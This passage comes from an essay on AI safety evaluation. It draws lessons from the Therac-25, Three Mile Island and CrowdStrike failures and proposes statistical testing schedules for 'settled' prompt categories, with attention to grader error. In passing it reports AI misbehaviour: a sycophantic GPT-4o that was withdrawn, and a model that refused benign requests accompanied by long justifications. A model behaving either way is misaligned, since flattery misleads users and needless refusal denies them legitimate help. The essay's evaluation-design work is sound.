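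AECL had also tested the software less than its claims suggested. Its quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

The best-understood accidents happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. According to Leveson and Turner, the clinic had by then used its Therac-25 for two years and treated more than 500 patients without a serious accident. On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key to skip through the other entries, which were right.

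The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time a software flaw kept it from registering changes. The screen showed the corrected treatment and the message "beam ready", but some settings were still those for X-rays. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested that the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, while the display showed an underdose. He died five months later. Three weeks after this accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within a month.

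Correcting a typing error is an ordinary input, but the fault was hard to find because it depended on typing speed. The clinic's physicist had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce it reliably, and an engineer at AECL couldn't reproduce it until the physicist told him to go faster. Over the two years in which the machine built its good record, the operator had become faster with experience, which made the accident more likely.

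Even without that complication, 500 patients is not a large sample. If each patient had the same risk of an overdose, treating 500 safely would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as one in 167.

The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class began. This might happen three times a week and then not again for months. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger worked out that the students were triggering the bug by editing the treatment settings in unusual ways. The fault had been only a nuisance for years because the hardware circuits had kept the beam off each time.

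The Therac-20's safety record therefore reflected its software and interlocks working together. AECL reused some of that software in the Therac-25 but removed much of the protection the interlocks had provided. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, and that software safe in one machine may not be safe in another. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson observes in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

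AECL's confidence also affected how hospitals investigated injuries. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It modified the machines and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". That December, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment. Hospital staff considered several explanations, including her heating pad, but according to Leveson and Turner they did not believe that the machine could be responsible, partly because of AECL's figure. They recorded the cause as unknown.

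Leveson and Turner warn against blaming accidents like these on a single cause. AECL had also documented its software poorly and failed to follow up early reports. A better safety analysis would at least have shown that patients' safety depended heavily on software whose errors nobody had assessed, though it might not have revealed the editing fault.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then failed to close. Coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it had closed. They cut back the emergency cooling water, and a large part of the reactor core melted, though the plant released little radiation.

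The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had paid too little attention to coolant losses of this size, and to their probability, when it reviewed plants for licences. The regulator had focused mostly on large pipe breaks. The plant's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that coolant would keep escaping unless the operators closed another valve, the block valve.

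Regulators naturally worry about a large break in a reactor's coolant pipes, because coolant pours out and the fuel can overheat very quickly. If the emergency system can handle a large break, people may assume it can also handle a small leak, as though the leak were just a milder version of the same problem.

A large break in a reactor's cooling system happens too fast for people to manage, so automatic equipment has to handle most of the response. A small leak can go on for hours, which gives operators time to misread their instruments and interfere with working equipment. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps had started automatically. A test of whether those pumps could handle a burst pipe would not show whether operators would leave them running during a slow leak.

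The licensing rules had other gaps. Applicants had to analyse accidents involving a single failure, but not two independent failures. The regulator also concentrated on equipment labelled "safety-related", and other equipment could go without review. Neither the relief valve nor the block valve behind it had this label, in each case because the other valve was there. Similarly, tests of harmful requests and tests of over-refusal both miss harmful answers to benign requests.

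This case is the closest of the four to testing a model only on dramatic prompts. The regulator put most of its effort into the accident that looked worst, and much less into one that was more likely and needed different skills to control. It did not ignore safety or test carelessly.

### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. More than eight million of them began to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already installed it.

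CrowdStrike sent out two kinds of update and treated them very differently. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new code went through several kinds of automated and manual testing. The company then installed it on its own computers, gave it to early adopters, and finally released it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

The July update was the other kind, Rapid Response Content. It contained rules describing suspicious behaviour for Falcon to detect. A program called the Content Validator checked new rules before release, but CrowdStrike did not roll them out in stages, and customers had much less control over when they arrived.

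The difference had a good reason, because attackers change their methods quickly and a rule that spent weeks in testing might arrive too late to stop them. The rules are also configuration data and, as CrowdStrike stresses, "not code or a kernel driver". But the code that reads them runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole computer. Classifying an update by what it contained did not account for the risk from what the computer would do with it.

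The error had been present for nearly five months, since CrowdStrike introduced a new template in February 2024 for rules about how programs communicate with each other. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the template's definition listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. If a rule used field 21, Falcon would try to read a value beyond the end of the list and crash.

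None of the tests had revealed this. CrowdStrike had used a fixed set of 12 automated test cases, chosen to represent how customers would use the template. Every rule in them had a wildcard in field 21, which matches any value, so the software did not need to read the field. The four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April also had wildcards there, but one of the two new rules in July did not. The Content Validator passed that rule because the validator also expected 21 inputs.

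CrowdStrike gives three grounds for releasing the July rules: the stress test of the template in March, trust in the validator and the success of the four earlier rules. Those earlier rules were no evidence about the faulty field, because they all used a wildcard there and never touched it. Another 400 rules with the same wildcard would have been no better. Even if the four had tested the field, Laplace's rule would give the next rule only a five in six chance of working, which is poor support for an update to millions of computers.

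CrowdStrike attributes the outage to a "confluence" of problems. If Falcon had checked the length of the list before reading from it, the mismatch would not have caused a crash. The company added that check and corrected the number of inputs. It also began testing each field with specific values, testing every new rule and releasing rules in stages.

### What the four cases share

In all four cases, people relied on earlier success and left something out of a test because of how it was classified. Reuse was important only in the Ariane 5 and Therac-25 cases.

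| Case | Earlier success that people relied on | What they reused | Classification that reduced testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Flights of Ariane 4 | Guidance software | Unit "fully qualified" on its own |
| Therac-25 | Years of use, partly on older machines | Software routines | Software errors outside the safety analysis |
| Three Mile Island | Years of nuclear power without known harm to the public | Not part of the commission's finding | Small leaks secondary, and valves not "safety-related" |
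| CrowdStrike | Four earlier rules | Nothing important, since the template was new | Configuration data, not code |

In three of the cases, the record looked good partly because something had been hiding the fault. Ariane 4 accelerated too slowly to produce a number large enough to trigger it, the Therac-20 had interlocks, and CrowdStrike's earlier rules had wildcards. The people who relied on these records could have asked what had changed since, but they would have needed to know which change mattered. For Ariane 5 this would have been fairly easy, because everyone knew the rocket had a new trajectory. AECL also knew it had removed interlocks, but not that they had been masking a bug. CrowdStrike had no reason to think a specific value in field 21 was unusual.

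Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry had run plants for many years with no evidence that they had hurt any member of the public. The Kemeny Commission found that belief in their safety had grown into a conviction, which helped explain why nobody had taken some key preventive steps. But a record of no harm to the public doesn't show how close plants had come to a serious accident.

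Several of the safeguards relied on the same assumption they should have checked. Ariane 5's backup unit ran the same software as the active one, and CrowdStrike's validator used the same mistaken count of 21 inputs. An AI developer may have a similar problem when it uses its own model as a grader. If the model under test gives dangerous advice because of an error that the grader shares, the grader will pass the advice. A different grader, or a human expert who occasionally reads the responses, is less likely to make the same mistake.

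### The objection from selecting on failure

These four cases can't show how often parts assumed safe fail, because all four are famous for something going wrong. Engineers constantly assume that parts are safe, usually with good reason, and commissions don't investigate rockets that reach orbit.

This is a strong objection, and Bayes' theorem shows why. Let A mean that engineers assumed a part was safe and skipped a test, and let F mean that the part caused a disaster. An evaluator deciding whether to skip a test wants P(F | A), the probability of disaster given the assumption:

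P(F | A) = P(A | F) × P(F) / P(A).

Studying disasters can only provide evidence about P(A | F), the share of disasters that began with an assumption that a component was safe. Suppose that share were 100%, but engineers had made 100,000 such assumptions and only four had ended in disaster. The probability that an assumption ended in disaster would be one in 25,000. These four cases don't give a fair estimate of P(A | F) either, because they were chosen for involving a presumption of safety, and the features they share are partly a result of that choice.

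The inquiries also give some indication of how often things go right. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with "literally thousands" of problems and potential failures. After the outage, CrowdStrike checked its other templates on every platform and found none with the wrong number of inputs.

Thomas Pigford, a member of the Kemeny Commission, raised a version of this objection at the time. In his *Supplemental View*, he pointed out that the commission had investigated one accident and, to a limited extent, similar events elsewhere, and that the facts it had gathered gave "no basis for concluding that reactors are unsafe".

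Failure rates calculated from these cases are misleading because we know the numbers only as a result of the accidents. One of the first six CrowdStrike rules for the new template crashed computers, and the Tyler clinic had two fatal overdoses in a little over 500 patients. Rates of one in six and one in 250 would be far too high as estimates for security updates and radiation treatments in general.

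A better figure needs a denominator that someone chose before the accident. Nuclear engineering has one. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated how often pipes of different sizes would break. It did not start from a famous accident, and it included the smaller breaks that received less attention in licensing. These were its median estimates:

| Diameter of the break | Expected breaks per 10,000 reactor-years | Share of all breaks |
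|---|---|---|
| More than 6 inches | 1 | 7% |
| 2 to 6 inches | 3 | 21% |
| Half an inch to 2 inches | 10 | 71% |

The estimates were uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction, but on these figures a regulator who concentrated on the largest breaks was addressing only 7% of the expected breaks. American power reactors had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident. Over that period, the chance of at least one break was about 33% for the smallest class and 4% for the largest. The estimates cover broken pipes, but a reactor can also lose coolant through a relief valve that sticks open.

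A large break is harder to survive than a small one, so a regulator can't set priorities by frequency alone. The study considered severity as well as frequency, and found that small breaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did. Pigford likewise wrote that engineers had analysed and predicted this type of accident before it happened. He argued from this that the accident gave no new reason to fear reactors, but it also means the regulator could have learned from existing studies that it was focusing on the wrong risks.

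The objection doesn't apply to this evidence, because the evidence doesn't depend on the accident having happened. It shows that, in one well-studied technology, the less dramatic failures accounted for most of the risk. To show that the same is true of language models, someone would have to make comparable estimates for prompts, including the ones presumed safe.

Even without a failure rate, the case histories can show whether a cheap test would have revealed the fault. For Ariane 5 and CrowdStrike, it clearly would have. A test that could prevent a loss 10,000 times its cost pays for itself on average if it has at least a one in 10,000 chance of preventing that loss. Skipping such a test can therefore be a mistake even when an engineer is right that the part is very probably safe.

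### How far the comparison applies to language models

Evaluators who retire a test because earlier models passed it are reasoning in a similar way. The earlier success may have depended on conditions that no longer hold, as it did with Ariane 5 and speed. For a language model, the condition might be what users ask, which tools the model can use or which safeguards surround it. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, did better on harmful requests with the instructions Anthropic gives it on its website than without them. A company that saw only the better score and built a product without those instructions would be in much the same position as AECL when it kept the software and dropped the interlocks.

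As with the wildcards, an AI safety test can appear to cover a category without exercising the behaviour that could go wrong. Zheng and colleagues' request for a story about a friendly robot is an example. Adding more requests for gentle stories would have made the score more precise, but dangerous advice would have been no easier to find.

The comparison is weaker at the level of individual components. Investigators could trace the loss of Ariane 5 to the conversion of one variable, and they recovered both inertial units from the debris. A language model has no separate component for recipes or tenancy agreements, because the same network produces every response. Training it for one purpose can therefore change its behaviour elsewhere, as it did in Fraser and colleagues' experiments.

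The guidance software on Ariane 5 was practically the same as on Ariane 4, so its record applied to the same program in new conditions. Because a single network handles every category, a new model can differ from its predecessor throughout, which makes the older model's record weaker evidence. The single network also means that a test in one category provides some information about the others. A model that gives careful answers about medicines will probably be more careful than average about electrical repairs, whereas a successful test of a rocket engine provides no information about the guidance system. Evaluators therefore have somewhat better grounds than the Ariane engineers for drawing conclusions about things they haven't tested, though OpenAI's diverging scores for gore and nonviolent illicit behaviour show that those conclusions can be wrong.

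Categories of prompts are also much less definite than parts. The inertial reference system was a box with connectors, and anyone who read the list of equipment in the simulations could see that the real one was missing. CrowdStrike's template had 21 fields, so the company could write a test for each and know when it had finished. Nobody can list everything people ask a language model. Evaluators define the categories themselves, usually by subject, and a model's failures may follow some other pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse benign requests that came with a long justification, and people can write such requests about any subject. An evaluator could test every subject with short prompts and miss this.

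Most bad chatbot responses also do less harm than the single error that destroyed Ariane 5, because each affects one conversation and the developer can often correct the model later. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. But a model update, like the CrowdStrike update, reaches a very large number of people almost at once, so a failure that is minor in each conversation can add up before anyone notices it. Agents that change files or submit forms can also cause damage that a later update won't undo.

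Most of the engineering faults were repeatable. The conversion would have failed every time on the Ariane 5 trajectory, so a single realistic simulation would have exposed it. Any CrowdStrike test with a specific value in field 21 could have revealed the mismatch. The Therac-25 is more like a language model. The same correction was harmless at one typing speed and fatal at another, and AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault at first. A model that samples its words can give a safe answer thousands of times before it gives a dangerous one to the same prompt, so passing one test in a category presumed safe is much weaker evidence of safety than one successful simulation of Ariane 5 would have been.

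## How much testing a settled category still needs

An evaluator has good reason to do little or no testing of a settled category. A test is useful only if its result could change a decision, and testing a category that really is safe rarely changes one. If a model fails on one ordinary prompt in 50,000, a 300-prompt test will find no failures 99.4% of the time, and the developer will release the model just as it would have without the test.

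The worst harms are also likely to come from prompts outside the settled category. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will probably disguise the request or attack the model's safeguards, and one success could do more harm than a great many bad recipes. If a contested failure does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, Neyman's rule allocates only about 1% of the test to the settled category. Failures that are common enough to matter should show up soon after launch. In a service with a million conversations a day, a failure that happens once in 500 conversations will happen about 2,000 times on the first day.

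People in other fields make the same case. *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) suggests that an ammunition factory with a long record of high quality may be testing far more than it needs to. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), accepts a similar principle for its ordinary audits. Its *National Research Program Overview* (2023) says the IRS "should only audit those returns most likely to have errors".

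These arguments are better reasons for a small test than for no test. The first assumes that the evaluator knows the failure rate is one in 50,000, but the evidence usually comes from earlier models. With dozens of settled categories, a new model may well do worse in at least one of them. If the failure rate in that category has risen to 2%, a test with 300 prompts has a 99.8% chance of producing at least one failure. Monitoring would probably reveal the problem too, but only after users had encountered it.

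### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 tests. For other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the exact formula, with the evaluator's chosen probability on the right-hand side. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

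In the invented two-category example, ordinary prompts make up 98% of traffic. After 300 clean tests (tests with no failures), the upper bound on their failure rate is 1%, or about 9,800 failures per million conversations. Contested prompts cause 1,000 failures per million. To show that ordinary prompts also cause at most 1,000, the evaluator needs 3 × 0.98/0.001 = 2,940 clean tests.

| Clean tests of ordinary prompts | Upper bound on their failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that bound | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 500 |
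|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 29,400 | 82% |
| 300 | 1% | 9,800 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,940 | 14% |
| 2,940 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 294 | Almost zero |

The old model in the example fails on one ordinary prompt in 500, so an evaluator who ran 300 tests would probably see no failures. An evaluator who ran 2,940 would almost certainly see some, should expect about six, and would learn that ordinary prompts are a bigger problem than contested ones.

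A small sample can therefore detect large changes well, but it measures a low failure rate poorly. The sample is still useful if it contains one failure, but the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% with 300 tests.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate can be much lower. Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that no patient had in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. In the example, the evaluator can't rule out 9,800 failures per million after 300 clean tests, but the true number is 1,960.

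Drug researchers also apply the rule to subgroups, such as one age group, where the bound is much looser. If an evaluator spreads 3,000 tests evenly over 50 equally common categories and finds no failures, the bound on the overall failure rate is 0.1%. Each category got only 60 tests, so the bound for each one is 5%. The model could fail on one prompt in 20 in one category, and both bounds would still hold.

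The tests must also be independent, so repeated runs of one prompt don't count as separate tests of the category. An evaluator can't pool clean results from three successive models and apply the rule to the total, because the bound would describe a mixture of the three, not the model about to be released.

### Grader error at low failure rates

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers of a trial that found no side effects should ask how many patients took part and how thoroughly the researchers looked. In a test of a language model, thoroughness depends on the grader. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean results rises only slightly, from 3/n to about 3.3/n. When failures are rare, wrongly flagging good responses causes much more trouble.

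Suppose a model fails 0.2% of the time and the evaluator collects 10,000 responses. The grader catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good responses.

| | Number of responses | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 18 |
| Good responses | 9,980 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 68 |

The raw failure rate is 0.68%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flags are mistakes. These mistakes also hide changes in the true rate. If a new model fails twice as often, the raw rate rises by only about a quarter, from 0.68% to 0.86%.

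The same grader would look accurate on contested prompts. If the true failure rate were 5%, it would report 4.98%, because the failures it missed would almost exactly balance the good responses it wrongly flagged. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that any imperfect grader has one failure rate at which its two kinds of error cancel. For this grader that rate is 4.8%, so it reports too many failures when the true rate is lower and too few when it is higher. A developer who checks a grader only on contested prompts could easily conclude that its scores need no correction.

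If the evaluator knows both error rates, they can correct the raw figure with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in a form suited to failure rates:

true rate = (flag rate − f) / (s − f),

where s is the share of failures that the grader catches and f is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags. Here that is (0.0068 − 0.005)/(0.9 − 0.005), or 0.2%.

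But f has to be very accurate. The next table shows what the evaluator would calculate from the same 68 flags with slightly different values of f.

| Assumed share of good responses wrongly flagged | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.31% |
| 0.5% (correct) | 0.20% |
| 0.6% | 0.09% |
| 0.7% | −0.02% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in f changes the estimated failure rate by more than half, and an error of two tenths can make the estimate negative. Human reviewers would need to label about 19,000 good responses to measure f to within a tenth of a point. Those responses would also need to be chosen carefully, because *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a conveniently collected set can have different error rates from the traffic the evaluator wants to measure.

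At five minutes each, people can read the 68 flagged responses in less than six hours, whereas reading all 10,000 would take more than 800. If the reviewers judge correctly, they will reject the 50 mistaken flags and confirm the 18 real failures. The workload is small because the low failure rate leaves few real failures to read and f limits the number of mistaken flags.

Reviewers who check only flagged responses don't see the failures that the grader missed. The evaluator can estimate how many it missed by giving the grader 100 responses already known to be bad. If it catches 90 of them, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%, so the 18 confirmed failures imply a total of 19 to 22. This estimate assumes that the known failures are about as hard to catch as the ones in the settled category. If nobody has seen a failure in that category, the evaluator has to invent some, and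 may make them too easy to catch.

The correction also doesn't work if the grader never catches the failures in question. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an ordering assistant for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated grader flagged no failures, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. For a grader that never flags anything, the formula gives 0/0, the same result as for a category with no tests.

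In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. The final check ignored these notes and reported a failure only if the assistant crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues studied a single product, so their figures may not apply to the graders that large developers use. Still, a developer can test for this fault in an afternoon by running a few known failures through the whole process and checking that the published count includes them.

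### Skip-lot inspection

Factories have long had formal rules for testing a reliable product less often. In skip-lot sampling, an inspector skips some batches, or lots, from a supplier whose earlier lots passed. *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990) traces the practice to a method that Harold Dodge introduced in 1955.

The US Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) uses a version of this for military rations. DLA's *Procedures for Alternative Skip-Lot End-Item Inspection Requirements* (2020) sets out these steps:

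1. Government inspectors start by checking every lot. A product such as vanilla pound cake becomes eligible for fewer checks after ten lots in a row pass and at least six months of steady production.
2. The inspectors then check one lot chosen at random from the next four. The supplier must not know which one until it has offered the lots for inspection.
3. After a year without a failure, they can check one lot from every six.
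4. If a lot fails, they go back to checking every lot for that kind of defect. Five lots in a row must pass, within the next ten, before they can skip again.

The inspectors check two lots in five on average, rather than one in four, because each new group of four begins right after the last lot they inspected. They never skip more than three lots in a row, so if a product suddenly goes bad, they will inspect a bad lot fairly soon.

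A new product can't enter the scheme. The supplier must report changes to its manufacturing method, tools, materials or key staff, and it loses its place if production stops for more than two months. DLA also excludes some inspections, including checks of flexible pouches for critical defects, no matter how good the record is.

An evaluator who drops a category after five good models is more lenient than this, requiring five good results instead of ten and then going from testing every model to testing none. The biggest difference is that a new model resembles a new product more than it resembles another lot of the same cake. The scheme fits better between releases, when an evaluator regularly samples a model that hasn't changed.

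The government can also skip lots because the supplier normally inspects every lot, and government inspectors review the records even for lots they skip. A developer that skips a category has no other check on it unless it monitors the model in use.

### The elusion test

In large American lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents from collections that may run to millions. Lawyers search by keyword or with software that predicts relevance, and set aside the rest, called the null set, without reading most of it. In an elusion test, they read a random sample of the null set to estimate what share is relevant after all.

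In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc*, a dispute over drug prices, magistrate judge Johnston (2018) ordered such a test. The drug company had objected that it would be expensive but offered no evidence of the cost. Johnston considered the sample small for a case of that size, and told the company to come back with evidence if that was wrong.

The order required 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The usual formula gives

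n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 2,400 documents,

however many millions are in the pile. A two-point margin sounds useless for measuring something that happens 0.2% of the time, but the formula assumes the worst case, in which half the pile is relevant. If none of the 2,400 documents is relevant, the rule of three puts the upper bound at 0.125%.

A patent case shows the limits of elusion testing. According to Favro, in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, the retailer Deal Genius read 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, or 0.08%, far below the 2% that lawyers might accept. But the null set had by then grown to 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained. Deal Genius had produced only 54 documents in the round that the test was checking. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic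 evidence, likewise warns in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that an elusion sample alone can make a search look more complete than it was.

The other side then proposed one more search term, which turned up 28 documents in the null set. All were relevant, and none were in the random sample. Favro thought this raised questions about how reliable the sample was. By my arithmetic, a random sample of that size had an 89% chance of missing all 28, so the result isn't surprising.

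The random sample gave a fair idea of how much was missing, and the targeted search was the way to find it. Evaluators need both methods for the same reason.

Lawyers also guard against reviewers who see what they expect to see. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost* describes a chicken price-fixing case in which the order had an expert review 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody had read, mixed together without labels. An evaluator can mix flagged and unflagged responses in the same way, so that reviewers don't know which ones a grader has already objected to.

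### Random tax audits

The IRS mostly audits returns it considers likely to contain errors, but its National Research Program audits a random sample. The IRS groups the sampled returns by characteristics such as income and self-employment, then weights the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report.

The IRS uses the random audits to update the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits. Because the formulas need accurate returns for comparison, the IRS considers audits that find nothing wrong "just as important" as those that lead to large corrections. Examiners must record even tiny errors, because one return can represent thousands of others. The IRS's *Campus Compliance Operations Site* (2026) requires staff to begin examining every return in the sample, so they can't drop the ones that look uninteresting.

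Random audits have critics inside the IRS. In CPA Academy's *Former IRS Officials Skeptical of Foul Play in Comey, McCabe Audits*, Toder explains that the audits use scarce staff and often bring in no money. Olson replies that without them the IRS would have to choose which returns to audit by opinion and guesswork, which would bias the selection.

The IRS has nevertheless shrunk the programme for budget reasons. *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, shows that the number of returns audited fell from about 45,000 for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2017. For 2021 the IRS split its 4,000 audits into two samples, which its staff track under the codes "explore" and "exploit". It selected 1,500 returns in a way that gave every return a chance of being chosen, and the other 2,500 because an audit was likely to change the tax bill by a large amount. A drawback of the smaller sample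 is that the number of audited returns claiming one major tax credit fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500.

The programme also shows how much a grader can miss. The IRS compares its examiners and estimates what the best of them would have found on every return. This raises the estimated tax lost through individuals' underreporting from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, which still leaves out anything that all the examiners overlook. When the IRS had a second group of specialists look at some very wealthy taxpayers' returns, they generally identified different problems from the first group. An evaluator could look for similar gaps by giving the same sample of responses to two unrelated graders.

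A random sample also depends on the selection being random. In 2022 a news report suggested that the IRS had not chosen some of these audits at random, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed the process in *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022). An AI developer can prepare for similar doubts by writing down its selection rule and random seed before it draws any prompts.

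### A testing schedule

An evaluator could combine these rules into a fairly simple schedule. The numbers below are for a hypothetical developer with 50 settled categories, and a real developer should adjust them based on how much harm a failure could cause.

The evaluator tests at least 300 prompts in every category, or 15,000 in all, plus 3,000 drawn at random from all settled traffic, for a total of 18,000. The category samples are used to detect large changes within each category. The random sample measures the overall rate and includes prompts that don't fit any listed category. Where possible, both sets come from real conversations, which the developer can replay as in deployment simulation. Combining the category results into one rate requires traffic shares or importance weights, because a rare category gets as many prompts as a common one.

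Each test should use fresh prompts. If a developer reuses a fixed set, its staff will learn which prompts are on it, and the model may eventually be trained on them. DLA keeps its choice of lots secret from suppliers for much the same reason.

| What has happened | What the evaluator tests |
|---|---|
| New model, or more training of the current one | Every category |
| New tool or system prompt | Every category, with the tool or system prompt in place |
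| New grader | The same responses with the old and new graders |
| No change | Each category once every four months, at a random time |
| Three confirmed failures in a category, or one grave one | That category every month, until five samples in a row are acceptable |

A new system prompt justifies a full test because it can greatly change a model's behaviour, as the scores for Claude Fable 5.1 with and without Anthropic's instructions showed. With a new tool, a mistake that was once harmless can delete a file. Occasional tests are still needed when the system hasn't changed, because users may have started asking for different things, as OpenAI found when people began to rely on ChatGPT for personal advice.

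The threshold of three failures is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the developer accepts a failure rate of one in 1,000, about 13 of the 50 categories will have at least one failure by chance, and reacting to each would waste a lot of effort. Only about one release in six would have a category with three or more by chance. The evaluator has a 94% chance of catching a category whose failure rate has risen to 2%, but only a 58% chance if it has risen to 1%. For grave failures, such as advice that could kill someone, one confirmed case is enough to act on.

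The developer should publish the results on difficult prompts and the results on representative ones in separate columns, and never average them. It should also list the categories it didn't test. A page from such a report might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Category | Failure rate on difficult prompts | Failures in representative sample | 95% upper bound in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
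| Self-harm | 12% | 1 in 300 | 1.6% |
| Household repairs | No difficult set | 0 in 300 | 1.0% |
| Travel planning | No difficult set | Not tested on this model | None |

The last row matters most to readers, because if a developer leaves travel planning out of the table, people may assume that the model passed in that category. Adding the label "Not tested on this model" takes almost no effort, and a developer could adopt it even if it rejected the rest of the schedule.

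### What it would cost and what it would miss

If each response costs two cents to produce and grade, the 18,000 tests cost $360. Anthropic generated far more prompts, 140,000 new ones, when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. A grader like the one in the example would flag about 120 responses, which a person could read in ten hours. Testing the model with and without its system prompt would double the cost but still take very little time from the experts who work on weapons or cyberattacks. The argument that testing settled categories takes resources from more dangerous ones is therefore weak for short text conversations.

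The cost argument for testing settled categories less is much stronger for agents. A task that takes an agent an hour might cost $5 and need its own simulated computer, so running 300 tasks in each of 50 categories would cost $75,000 for every release. Running 60 tasks per category would cut this to $15,000, but if the agent passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate in that category would still be about 5% at 95% confidence. It would make sense to spend more on categories where the agent can do something irreversible, such as sending money, and less on those where it can only read.

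Drawing prompts from real conversations also reduces users' privacy, because people will read some of those conversations. Outside evaluators can use public conversations, but these contain few of the long tasks that agents now do.

The schedule would miss most rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, 18,000 tests have about a 16% chance of producing one. The schedule could also miss a small cluster of bad prompts inside a large category, just as Deal Genius's sample missed the 28 documents. Evaluators would still need importance sampling, targeted searches and users' complaints to find these failures.

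More tests wouldn't reveal a failure that the graders don't recognise, such as a sycophantic reply that pleases the user, the grader and the human reviewer. Testing single replies also wouldn't reveal harm that builds up over weeks of conversation with the same person. And because the sample consists of ordinary use, a perfect result would be no evidence about how the model responds to someone trying to make it fail.
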